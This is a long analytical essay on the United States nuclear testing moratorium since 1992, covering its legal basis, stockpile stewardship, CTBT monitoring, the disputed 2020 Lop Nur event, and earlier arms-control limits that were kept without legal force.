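The amendment also required the president to produce a plan for an international test ban by the same date, so the moratorium helped bring about the CTBT. The final law added an exception that lifts the American ban if a foreign state tests after 30 September 1996. Congress put these provisions in an energy and water spending bill. Bush could not veto the testing section without vetoing the rest, and he signed the bill on 2 October.

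Clinton extended the moratorium in 1993, and the United States never held any of the 15 tests. The Arms Control Association's *A Former Nuclear Test Site's New Role* describes the tower for Icecap, a planned joint test with Britain, still standing in Nevada among trailers full of instruments. The prospect of a treaty was helping to protect the moratorium by 1996, when Senators Jon Kyl and Harry Reid tried to loosen the approaching cut-off. The Clinton administration replied, in a letter reprinted in the Congressional Record, that their amendment risked derailing the treaty negotiations just as they might be about to succeed.

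### What the law still forbids

The rules for the 15 tests expired in 1996, which left only the ban on testing after the cut-off date, with an exception if a foreign state tested after that date. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, and North Korea followed in 2006. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) quotes the exception and notes that several foreign states have tested since the cut-off. On a plain reading, India's tests lifted the American prohibition, and no president since then has needed Congress to repeal it.

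Congress re-enacted the cut-off on 18 December 2025, when it moved the provision to another part of the federal code. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons* (2025), still lifts the ban if a foreign state tests "after this date", meaning 30 September 1996. Congress was probably just reorganising the code, since it kept the old date, though re-enacting a provision that no longer had any effect could be read as an attempt to restart the ban.

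The bill's clause on underground tests repeated the wording of the older law, so it neither authorised the Pentagon to resume them nor blocked them. The Washington Times (2025) nevertheless reported that the bill would authorise the Pentagon to resume the tests. Dina Titus, a Democratic congresswoman from Nevada, said in a statement from her office, *Rep. Titus Statement on Passage of the FY26 National Defense Authorization Act*, that the bill contained provisions to block them.

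Nevada's representatives have since asked for a stronger ban, which suggests that they do not rely on the present one. In *Member Day Testimony Before the House Armed Services Committee*, Titus (2026) urged her colleagues in April to prohibit explosive tests. In June, Steven Horsford, also of Nevada, proposed a replacement for the clause that dates from 1992. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would have allowed an American test only after a new foreign test or for a technical need, and would also have required the president to get Congress's approval and give it 180 days' notice.

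The United States faces firmer legal limits on other kinds of nuclear test. It is a party to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which forbids tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limits underground tests to 150 kilotons. Congress also forbids spending to maintain the ability to test in the atmosphere. The main legal obstacle to an underground test within the 150-kiloton limit is the disputed duty of a CTBT signatory not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

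### How the laboratories manage without tests

In a modern warhead, conventional explosives crush a plutonium core until a chain reaction starts, and the energy from that first explosion sets off a larger second stage. Engineers can check the early steps without a nuclear explosion. They take sample warheads apart to test the components, and they X-ray mock cores as explosives crush them. In subcritical experiments, they use explosives on real plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. They rely on computer models for the later stages and check the models against data from the 1,054 nuclear tests the United States has conducted.

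Clinton set up this programme, called stockpile stewardship, through directives in 1993. Its funding has since grown, and the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, asked for $4.2 billion for the programme's research and engineering in fiscal 2026, $1.1 billion more than the year before. Congress authorised $26 billion for the whole agency in fiscal 2026, and the House Armed Services Committee has backed $32.76 billion for 2027, according to Defense Daily. Much of this pays for producing and modernising weapons, so the total does not measure the cost of avoiding nuclear tests, but it does show that the weapons laboratories can keep large budgets without them.

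In the defence authorization act for fiscal 2003, Congress also required the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of the nuclear forces to assess the stockpile's safety, reliability and performance each year. Their assessments go through the secretaries of energy and defence to the president and Congress. If an urgent fault required a test, officials would report it without waiting for the annual assessment.

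This makes it harder to call for a test on vague grounds, because a president who says the warheads need one must either cite the directors or contradict them. In May 2020, the press reported that officials in Trump's first administration had discussed a test. That July, Titus told the House that the administration's own NNSA had just reported no technical reason to resume testing (Titus, 2020, *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021*). The agency's head said the same in August 2024, under Biden.

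The directors have an interest in the answer, since their laboratories receive the money for maintaining warheads without tests. However, they would also take much of the blame if a warhead failed, and in 1999 they said openly that the programme might not succeed.

Stewardship also keeps testing possible, because it employs the people and maintains the site that a test would need. New warhead designs are also a risk to the moratorium. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts expect them to lead to demands for explosive tests, and a new design has no past tests of its own for comparison. The laboratories already want more data. They had carried out 17 subcritical experiments by June 2002 (Congressional Research Service 2002) and only 17 more in the next 23 years, but the NNSA plans to reach three a year by the end of the decade.

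### Policy from Clinton to Trump

Until 2025 a change of party in the White House altered American policy on the treaty much more than it altered policy on testing.

| Administration | Ratifying the CTBT | Explosive testing | Readiness to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | Signed the treaty and sought ratification | Kept the moratorium | 24 to 36 months after an order |
| George W. Bush | Opposed | Kept the moratorium | Tried to shorten the time to 18 months |
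| Obama | Promised to pursue it; no vote | Kept the moratorium | No separate budget since fiscal 2010 |
| Trump, first term | Would not seek it | Kept the moratorium after discussing a test | Goal still 24 to 36 months |
| Biden | In favour; no vote | Kept the moratorium | 36 months for a basic test |
| Trump, second term | No request for a vote | Ordered testing; no explosion by November 2026 | Goal still 24 to 36 months in August 2025 |

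Republican presidents could oppose the treaty but keep the moratorium because the treaty would have bound their successors, while a moratorium left the choice open. For Democrats, the moratorium preserved most of what the treaty would have achieved while they waited for the Senate to change its mind.

Support for the treaty organisation in Vienna also continued under both parties, though with limits. George W. Bush's administration stopped paying for on-site inspection work but continued to fund the monitoring network. Trump's first administration promised in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review to keep supporting the organisation and its sensors.

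Congress has paid to keep the option of testing open since the moratorium began. For fiscal 1994 it set aside $211.3 million to maintain the Nevada site and the ability to resume underground tests there, according to an earlier version of the U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons*. Readiness no longer has its own budget and depends on the wider stewardship programme. A National Academies study found in 2012 that environmental, health and safety rules would delay a test more than restoring equipment would. A president could waive those rules by declaring a national emergency.

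### Halts in other countries

Eight countries have announced nuclear tests, and their treaty status does little to explain which have stopped. The totals below come from *Good news*, a CNN article (Lendon, 2026). The American government's figure for American tests, 1,054, is higher because it includes 24 joint tests with Britain.

| State | Last announced test | Number of tests | CTBT |
|---|---|---|---|
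| Soviet Union / Russia | October 1990 | 715 | Ratified, then revoked |
| Britain | November 1991 | 45 | Ratified |
| United States | September 1992 | 1,030 | Signed |
| France | January 1996 | 210 | Ratified |
| China | July 1996 | 45 | Signed |
| India | May 1998 | 3 | Not signed |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | 2 | Not signed |
| North Korea | September 2017 | 6 | Not signed |

Britain tested in Nevada, so it had to stop when the United States did. President François Mitterrand suspended French testing in 1992, but his successor, Jacques Chirac, resumed it in 1995 and conducted six tests in the Pacific. Chirac presented them as a final series, and France then signed and ratified the CTBT. China kept testing until shortly before the treaty opened for signature. Clinton did not resume American testing in response to the French or Chinese tests.

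India and Pakistan each declared a moratorium after their 1998 tests and have kept it for 28 years without signing the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. North Korea announced a halt to nuclear tests in 2018. Its leader, Kim Jong Un, said at the start of 2020 that he no longer felt bound by it, but the country has not conducted a nuclear test since.

Countries give up different amounts by not testing. The United States has conducted the most nuclear tests and has better computer models than its rivals. One analyst quoted by the Congressional Research Service argued that renewed American testing would therefore let Russia and China catch up. If so, even an American government concerned only with military advantage has good reason to prefer that no country test. This argument explains Russian and Chinese restraint less well, since they might gain more from testing again, but if either tested first,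 the United States would have a reason to follow.

### The order to test "on an equal basis"

Trump posted his order on 30 October 2025 (29 October in Washington) while visiting South Korea, shortly after Russia announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. He addressed it to the "Department of War", his name for the Pentagon, and gave other countries' testing programmes as the reason.

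The Pentagon tests missiles, but the Energy Department conducts nuclear explosions. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that Trump might therefore have meant missile flights, which the United States already conducts regularly. His officials did not agree on an explanation. Vice President JD Vance said that the country sometimes had to test its arsenal to make sure it worked, then added that "we know that it does work properly". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called resuming tests "very responsible". On 2 November Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the planned tests were "not nuclear explosions" and would involve only the other parts of a weapon (Losey 2025, *Experts*).

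On 5 November Putin responded by directing the Russian military to begin preparing for tests, Lendon reports. Russia still said it would not test first, so the instruction only made it easier to respond quickly if another country tested.

On 14 January 2026, the current interval without a known nuclear explosion became the longest since 1945. The previous longest was eight years and four months, from Pakistan's last test in May 1998 to North Korea's first in October 2006.

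A month later American policy seemed to move away from Wright's explanation. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, said that the United States would return to testing and was ready to match the small explosions it accuses China and Russia of conducting in secret (Tandon, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, 2026). He ruled out a return to tests like Ivy Mike, the huge hydrogen bomb explosion of 1952. The 1963 treaty already forbids such tests. China and Russia deny the accusations, and independent experts did not immediately accept the American claim that China conducted a test in 2020 (OPB, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

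Yeaw drew his argument from the 1999 debate. He quoted Paul Robinson, the former Sandia director who had warned the Senate about an unverifiable ban, as saying that a country that kept strictly to zero yield while its adversaries tested would be at an "intolerable disadvantage" (The Washington Times (2026)). China's foreign ministry called the accusation a pretext for American tests and urged Washington to renew the five nuclear powers' commitment to a moratorium, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026).

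Congress has not settled the matter. In the spring, some Republican Senate offices considered proposing that the Energy Department prepare more fully to conduct extremely small explosive tests. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems* reported in July that the Senate committee working on the annual defence bill took up no amendments on testing. In August, Yeaw again said that suspected Chinese testing justified American preparations (Salem 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*).

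The only publicised underground explosion since then used chemical explosives. The Energy Department set it off in a Nevada tunnel in September 2026 to learn how to detect foreign nuclear tests muffled by "decoupling", usually by firing the device inside a large cavity (KTNV's *Nevada test site experiment develops tools to counter 'decoupled' nuclear blasts*). That month Daryl Kimball, who now directs the Arms Control Association, said the administration had taken no active steps towards a nuclear explosion that year, though he believed the White House was still exploring its options (the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30*, 2026). In November the head of the CTBTO, Robert Floyd, told Kommersant that the global moratorium still existed.

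If Trump's order had meant a full underground test, the government's own timetable would place it between October 2027 and October 2028. The absence of an American test by November 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than Kimball's observation that nobody had begun preparing for one, although outsiders might not notice preparations for a very small test.

### What has carried the halt

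The 1992 law started the moratorium, but its prohibition probably lapsed in May 1998, and the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty seventeen months later. The United States still did not resume testing, under presidents of both parties and through six North Korean tests. By then the moratorium had lost most of its legal support and many of the politicians who had created it, so something else must have kept it going.

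The moratorium has lasted mostly because of technical substitutes for testing. Weapons agencies told successive administrations that there was no technical reason to test, which removed the strongest argument for doing so. Stopping was also easier than resuming, because it required no president to scrap weapons, while resuming would have taken years and provoked opposition in Nevada, where the government held more than 900 tests. But a president can want a test for reasons unrelated to reliability. In 2020 some advocates saw one as a way to put pressure on Russia and China in arms talks, an argument that laboratory directors could not rebut with a technical assessment.

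Fear of other countries' tests explains why the United States has kept the moratorium, because it would lose part of its lead if they resumed testing. This fear probably mattered more to presidents than the international norm against testing, although the two are hard to separate. The UN Security Council endorsed the norm in 2016 in a resolution with 42 co-sponsors, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026). Even the present administration justifies testing by accusing others of having tested first, so it apparently sees a disadvantage in being the first to break the halt. That disadvantage could come from the norm, from the tests that might follow, or from both.

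Since 2025 the fear of prompting other countries to test has become a less reliable reason for the United States to maintain its moratorium. The officials who want to resume testing have not identified a faulty warhead, and their main argument is that Russia and China already test. A government that believes this no longer expects its own restraint to keep them from testing.

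## What monitoring shows about whether the moratorium is kept

Sensors can check only part of the claim that Russia and China already test in secret. They would very probably have detected a full-sized underground explosion, and they have recorded none since North Korea's test in 2017, but they cannot rule out a very small one.

### How the network works

The CTBT's International Monitoring System uses four kinds of station. Seismic stations record ground vibrations and matter most for underground tests. Hydroacoustic stations listen for explosions in the oceans, where sound travels very far. Infrasound stations detect air-pressure waves too low for people to hear, such as those from a blast in the atmosphere. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. These provide the most direct evidence of a nuclear test, because a large chemical explosion can shake the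 ground much as a nuclear one does. By February 2026, 307 of the planned 337 facilities were certified and operating, according to Floyd (2026), the head of the treaty organisation.

Many seismic stations are arrays, groups of sensors spread over several kilometres. Combining 16 sensors can in theory reveal signals four times weaker than one sensor could detect. Computers in Vienna match detections from different stations to likely events, and analysts review the results and publish a bulletin. Kitov (2026) estimated in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that this bulletin is complete only down to about magnitude 4 for western China and its surroundings. Stations record many smaller tremors that never appear in the bulletin.

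Floyd (2026) says in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* that the network can detect nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb, and that it detected all six North Korean tests. It can detect much smaller explosions at former test sites, where analysts can compare a new signal with recordings of old tests. Arms Control Today quotes two experts at the Livermore weapons laboratory who wrote in 2020 that such comparisons may reveal underground explosions of a few tons or less.

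Comparing seismic signals with those of past events can also clear a country of suspicion. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the signals from a magnitude 4.8 event near China's Lop Nur test site looked more like those of earlier earthquakes in the region than those of past nuclear tests.

In 1996 the signatories set up a preparatory commission so that the monitoring network would be ready by the time the treaty took effect, and their contributions have paid for the network ever since. China, Russia and the United States all contribute, although the American payment for 2026 was still outstanding in August, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) from SWP, a German foreign policy institute.

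Even governments that dislike the treaty have a reason to help pay for the monitoring network, because only signatories receive its data. *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* (Kimball, 2019) reports that in 2017 the first Trump administration told Congress that a weaker network could deprive the United States of "an irreplaceable source" of monitoring data. The United States would also lose access to that data if a president withdrew its signature.

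The main tool still missing is on-site inspection, which the treaty allows only after entry into force. If 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council approved, a team could then search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 kilometres across, for radioactive traces and other physical evidence. Osugi points out that two milder tools must also wait: a formal procedure for asking a government to explain a suspicious event, and voluntary notice of chemical explosions above 300 tonnes.

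### What counts as a nuclear explosion

The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, so the zero-yield standard, which rules out any self-sustaining chain reaction, is an interpretation of the text. Negotiators had discussed for years whether to permit low-yield tests before Clinton adopted zero yield as the American position in August 1995. That month JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, reported that nobody had made a persuasive case for using tiny nuclear tests to detect small changes in the performance of American weapons.

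The standard forbids hydronuclear tests, in which the chain reaction sustains itself but releases very little energy, and permits subcritical experiments. According to SWP, an American subcritical experiment releases fission energy comparable to about 0.1 milligrams of TNT. The line between the two is therefore far below what the monitoring network can measure from a distance.

Officials and experts disagree about whether Russia and China accept this standard. Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, then director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, claimed in 2019 that Russia had not affirmed it. Kimball cites several statements to the contrary. China's chief negotiator said in March 1996 that the treaty would ban any test explosion releasing nuclear energy, "without any threshold". The chief American negotiator, Stephen Ledogar, testified under oath in 1999 that Russia and the other recognised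 nuclear powers had committed themselves to zero yield. In 2017 Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, co-wrote an article saying the ban applied "whatever the yield".

These statements are good evidence of a shared public position, but they are not treaty text. Arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis suggests in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) that China and Russia may still think the treaty lets them produce small chain reactions. If he is right, a government could release some nuclear energy and sincerely deny having tested a weapon.

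### The charge against Russia

In May 2019 Ashley said that Russia was "probably" not keeping its moratorium to the zero-yield standard. When a reporter asked whether Russia had actually tested or had only equipped its Arctic site to do so, he would say only that it had the capability. Two weeks later his agency said that Russia had conducted tests "that have created nuclear yield", but did not give their dates or sizes or any supporting data.

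Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called the accusation "a crude provocation". Ryabkov said Russia was fully complying with the treaty, which it had ratified at that point, and with its own moratorium.

The charge also differed from what the US government had said before. In December 2015 a senior State Department official had told Congress that only North Korea had tested with a nuclear yield this century. Kimball, who campaigns for the treaty, suspected that new political appointees had reinterpreted old intelligence. That explanation looks weaker now, because the State Department kept making the charge in its annual compliance reports after Trump left office in 2021. But the public still has no recorded event to examine, so outsiders cannot check the charge for themselves.

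Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, doubted that any very small Russian tests would matter much militarily. He thought they would most likely concern the safety and reliability of existing warheads.

### The tremor of 22 June 2020

The accusation against China is easier to examine because it includes a date. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and hidden it by muffling the blast. He added that China was preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons, and that Trump's order to test "on an equal basis" referred to Russian and Chinese testing (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). This was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its obligations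 as a signatory.

The same day, Floyd said that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time. China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited this statement when he denied the charge, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

On 17 February Assistant Secretary of State Yeaw said that a seismic station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded a tremor of magnitude 2.75. He said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. The station belongs to the International Monitoring System, and Liang, Kimball and Flatoff observe in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* that the administration was therefore relying on a network created by a treaty it opposes. Floyd then confirmed that the network had detected two very small events at 09:18 UTC, 12 seconds apart. They were far below the 500-tonne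 level, and he said that nobody could confidently establish their cause from this data alone.

Osugi finds it unclear why Floyd had not mentioned the two events earlier. The limits of the routine bulletin may explain this. For 21 to 23 June, it lists only one event in the area Kitov studied, a magnitude 3.9 tremor more than an hour after the alleged test. When Kitov compared the same recordings with past signals, he found 30 events in three days. Their timing suggested to him that most came from open-pit mining and other industry, though no analyst had yet reviewed these automatic results. Small tremors are evidently common there, so it is unsurprising that Lewis found no sign of a test in public seismic data.

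According to Newsday, Yeaw told the Conference on Disarmament that the signal indicated a "single fire explosion", unlike typical mining blasts.

NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, independently found the 09:18 signal and estimated its size at 3 to 15 tonnes. The compressional waves, which push and pull the ground along their path, were strong compared with the shear waves, which shake it from side to side. Explosions often produce that pattern, but an earthquake can look the same, especially when only one good station has recorded it. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, told NPR there was no "really strong conclusive evidence" either way.

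The location is also uncertain. SWP places the source beneath the test site. But according to Deep Cuts, a group of American, German and Russian arms control experts, the treaty organisation's coordinates are more than 100 kilometres from the site's northern edge. NORSAR warned that nobody could locate the source precisely, so the coordinates do not rule out Lop Nur. SWP also suggests that the second signal came from an underground chamber collapsing after the blast. But the organisation's positions for the two signals are about 60 kilometres apart. Unless the errors are very large, one explosion and its collapsing chamber cannot explain both signals, and a single inspection could not have covered both places.

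An explosion in a large cavity produces a weaker seismic signal, so the explosion could have been larger than the tremor suggests. Assuming that the blast was muffled in this way, SWP calculates a yield too high for an ordinary permitted experiment and concludes that the explosion was probably nuclear. The reasoning is partly circular, because the conclusion that China had something to hide depends on assuming that China muffled the blast. The treaty allows chemical explosions, and one of about ten tonnes in close contact with the rock might have produced a similar signal.

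Satellite images do not settle whether China conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur in 2020. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared commercial images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. Such images can show new digging, roads or collapsed ground, but a small blast deep in an existing tunnel might leave nothing visible, and China could have used another part of the site. When Osugi wrote, no one had announced finding radioactive traces, which would have been the best proof of a nuclear explosion, but a well-sealed test might have released too little to detect.

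American intelligence agencies may have better evidence than they have published. According to VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, Yeaw acknowledged that some countries might not fully trust American assessments and said he believed more information would come. Those countries have some grounds for caution, since the CIA initially mistook an earthquake for a Russian nuclear test in 1997 (PISM, *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, 2026). The public evidence from June 2020 is compatible with a small Chinese explosion, but it does not establish that there was one, let alone that it was nuclear.

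### Why the doubts persist

The United States is trying to improve its own ability to detect muffled tests. In the Nevada tunnel experiment of 30 September 2026, the NNSA used radioactive tracers as well as chemical explosives. Researchers measured the result with seismometers, infrasound and electromagnetic sensors, and instruments that sampled gases and tracers. They will use the data to check their models of underground explosions and refine the software that detects them, according to NNSA (2026).

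The agency's announcement said the United States had "determined" that China conducted the test, while The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) called this an allegation. Better American models may make later accusations more accurate, but China is unlikely to accept a finding that depends on its accuser's analysis. Other countries also had to take Washington's word that the experiment, an underground blast at a nuclear test site, was chemical, which is the same position Washington complains of being in.

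Scientists have proposed ways for a government to prove such a claim. A nuclear explosion releases a burst of neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock. *Neutrino monitoring of explosions for excluding fission yield* (2026) examines whether a nearby detector, with no physical connection to the experiment, could confirm that a blast produced none. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) proposes measuring the radiation from debris left in the vessel after a very small test, which can indicate how much energy the chain reaction released. Both methods require the host government to allow equipment at or near its test site.

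Governments have so far failed to agree on that kind of access:

- In 2002 a Russian presidential adviser suggested extra sensors at test sites and exchanges of geological data, though Russia expected these to follow American ratification.
- The Biden administration invited observers from the other four recognised nuclear powers to Nevada. Russia and China declined.
- Yeaw said in February 2026 that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States permits near its own site.

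In April Yeaw told a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that the United States had sent Russia and China detailed proposals covering nuclear testing. He said both had shown "some willingness to engage" (Yeaw 2026, *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*).

Without access, an accused government has no accepted way to clear itself, and its accuser has to convince only its own leaders. Yeaw has said that American testing on an equal basis "presumes a response to a prior standard" set by China or Russia, so the American decision would depend on what Washington believes those countries have done. If Washington were wrong, the United States could end a moratorium that nobody had broken, and Russia has said it would follow.

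Inspections would make it harder for a country to justify a nuclear test on suspicion alone, because inspectors could collect evidence that other governments could judge for themselves. They would not remove this danger entirely. Reagan cited Soviet violations when he abandoned SALT II's limits, even though the treaty had a standing commission for disputes.

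## Other nuclear agreements observed or abandoned without legal force

Four other cases help to show whether SALT II and the testing moratorium were unusual. The SALT I Interim Agreement and New START both expired, and START II never took effect. The fourth case is a 150-kiloton limit on underground tests, which Washington and Moscow both promised to observe although neither had ratified it. Washington had accused Moscow of secretly breaking a testing limit once before, in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration charged that Soviet tests exceeded this one.

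### SALT I after its expiry in 1977

The Interim Agreement of 1972 froze the number of missile launchers on each side for five years while negotiators worked on SALT II. It allowed the United States 1,054 ICBM launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,600. Its protocol, reprinted by the National Academies, let each side add submarine missiles above a baseline only if it gave up an equal number of older launchers.

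The Ford administration hoped to reach further agreement before the expiry date of 3 October 1977, according to the Ford Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*. A State Department bulletin in the Ford Library explained that after a lapse, the Soviet Union could add heavy ICBMs without restriction and build more submarines without dismantling old ICBMs.

In late September 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union thought they were close to agreeing on SALT II. Carter and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed on two of the treaty's later ceilings, 1,320 and 820, but still differed over the limit on launchers of all MIRVed missiles. Carter wanted 1,200 and Gromyko 1,250. Carter said the gap between 1,200 and 1,320 left room for bombers with cruise missiles, which would offset the Soviet advantage in heavy missiles. Gromyko thought the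 work had entered "the home stretch", according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The two governments took almost 21 more months to finish the treaty.

To cover the gap, each government issued its own statement that month. Each said, in nearly the same words, that it intended to do nothing inconsistent with the Interim Agreement or with the aims of the ongoing talks, provided the other showed similar restraint. They signed no joint document and set no end date.

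This form avoided a vote in Congress. Under the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, the executive could oblige the United States to limit its armaments only by treaty or with further legislation. Richard Nixon had therefore obtained a joint resolution before the Interim Agreement took effect in 1972, and a formal extension would have needed similar approval. It would also have reopened an awkward debate, because the Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States, and Senator Henry Jackson had persuaded Congress in 1972 to ask that any later treaty give the United States levels no lower than the Soviet Union's.

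The Carter administration held that a statement of intention created no obligation, so the law did not apply. This was a reasonable reading, but it meant that American forces stayed under the same limits without Congress approving an extension. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and the chief negotiator, Paul Warnke, briefed senators in secret that November. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee released a censored transcript the next year as *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978).

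American negotiators had also used a unilateral statement in 1972, with less success. The Interim Agreement did not cover mobile ICBMs, because the Soviet Union would not accept a ban. The American delegation then declared that it would consider deploying such missiles inconsistent with the agreement's objectives, according to Aerospace Corporation (2021). The two governments disagreed on that issue, whereas in 1977 each stated the same intention and made it conditional on the other's conduct.

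The SALT I limits outlasted their legal term by more than eight years, longer than the agreement itself had been in force. Both governments had probably expected to observe them without legal force for only months. Reagan included the limits in his 1982 promise not to undercut the SALT agreements and dropped them with SALT II in May 1986.

### The 150-kiloton limit

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. From 31 March 1976, it banned underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. In May 1976, Gerald Ford and Brezhnev signed the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, which set the same limit for individual explosions in civil engineering so that neither country could disguise a larger weapon test as a civil project. Both governments said they would observe the limit while the treaties awaited ratification, which took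 until December 1990.

The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty required each side to give the other geological data about its test sites and the yields of some past explosions, which would have made the treaty's limit on test yields easier to verify. But the exchange was due only at ratification, and the Reagan administration refused to ratify without better verification, so it did not receive the data.

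In January 1984 Reagan told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation", but acknowledged that the evidence was ambiguous. His report relied on the object-and-purpose obligation because both countries had signed and neither had said that it would not ratify. It also concluded that the Soviet Union, by encrypting missile-test data, had violated a legal obligation under SALT II until 1981, when the United States made clear that it would not ratify the treaty, and a political commitment after that.

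The charge depended on how analysts estimated yield from readings at distant seismic stations. They used the equation *m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀*Y*, where *m* is the seismic magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and *a* and *b* come from explosions of known size. The United States had data on many such explosions in Nevada but almost none in the Soviet Union. The hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of the signal, while the older, colder rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, transmits it well. An explosion there therefore produces a higher magnitude than one of equal yield in Nevada.

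Many seismologists put the difference at 0.3 to 0.4 of a magnitude unit. Because the scale is logarithmic, an uncorrected difference of 0.35 multiplies the estimated yield by nearly three if *b* is 0.75, and a lawful Soviet test of 150 kilotons looks like one of about 440. Government analysts applied a correction, so the dispute was over whether it was large enough. A correction too small by 0.15 would still make a 150-kiloton explosion look like one of about 240.

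Individual estimates also scattered widely. When a country often tested close to the limit, some estimates would exceed it even if every explosion complied, so analysts had to consider the whole pattern of tests. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the pattern was consistent with Soviet compliance.

That summer each government let the other measure one of its explosions. Soviet scientists attended an American test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists attended a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The teams placed cables in holes close to the device. As the shock wave crushed the cables, instruments measured how quickly the undamaged length shortened. This gave the speed of the shock wave in nearby rock, from which the yield can be calculated without assuming how the earth carries seismic waves to distant stations.

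Both explosions were between 100 and 150 kilotons, yet the Soviet one produced the higher seismic magnitude, as advocates of a larger correction had expected. Analysts could now compare signals from earlier tests at the same Soviet site with those from an explosion of known yield. The measurement greatly weakened the American charge, but a single explosion could not prove that every earlier test had complied, and it did not calibrate the Soviet Arctic site.

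In June 1990 George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed new protocols allowing on-site measurement of larger explosions under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty. The Senate consented to both treaties by 98 to 0, and they entered into force on 11 December. The Soviet Union had held its last test seven weeks earlier, so all its testing under the 150-kiloton limit took place before the limit was legally binding.

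Observing the limit constrained both sides fairly little. Designers could still test most parts of a weapon below 150 kilotons and fire larger designs at reduced yield. The case also shows that restraint can survive an accusation of cheating. Reagan made a similar charge about SALT II, but the testing limit, unlike SALT II, did not require him to scrap submarines, and better measurements could narrow the dispute over testing.

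### START II and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

George H. W. Bush and Yeltsin signed START II in January 1993. The treaty would have required deep cuts, to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed long-range warheads on each side. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) notes that they also agreed to eliminate all land-based missiles with multiple warheads. These missiles were the core of the Russian force.

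The US Senate approved START II by 87 votes to 4 in January 1996. In September 1997 the United States and Russia signed a protocol that moved the deadline for the cuts from 2003 to the end of 2007, which would give Russia more time to pay for them. They also signed amendments to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that specified which defences against shorter-range missiles it allowed and which former Soviet states belonged to it. Jesse Helms later demanded to see these amendments before he would hold hearings on the test ban.

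The Russian parliament approved START II and its 1997 protocol in April 2000, with two conditions. Russia would not exchange instruments of ratification until the United States had ratified the protocol and the ABM agreements, and Russia could leave START II if the United States left the ABM Treaty. The conditions had a military rationale. Missiles with many warheads are a cheap way to overwhelm defences, so scrapping them would be riskier for Russia if the United States could build as many interceptors as it liked.

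Both legislatures had approved START II, but the Senate had approved only the 1993 text. Clinton never submitted the 1997 agreements, which Republicans who wanted missile defences would probably have defeated. His successor, George W. Bush, wanted to leave the ABM Treaty altogether, and the United States withdrew on 13 June 2002.

The next day Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound to avoid acts that would defeat START II's purpose. This ended its duty as a signatory about as clearly as Bolton had ended the American duty under the Rome Statute five weeks earlier. Neither government had much reason to rescue START II, because in May they had signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, which let Russia keep its multiple-warhead missiles. The new treaty had fewer monitoring measures of its own, but inspections under START I continued until 2009.

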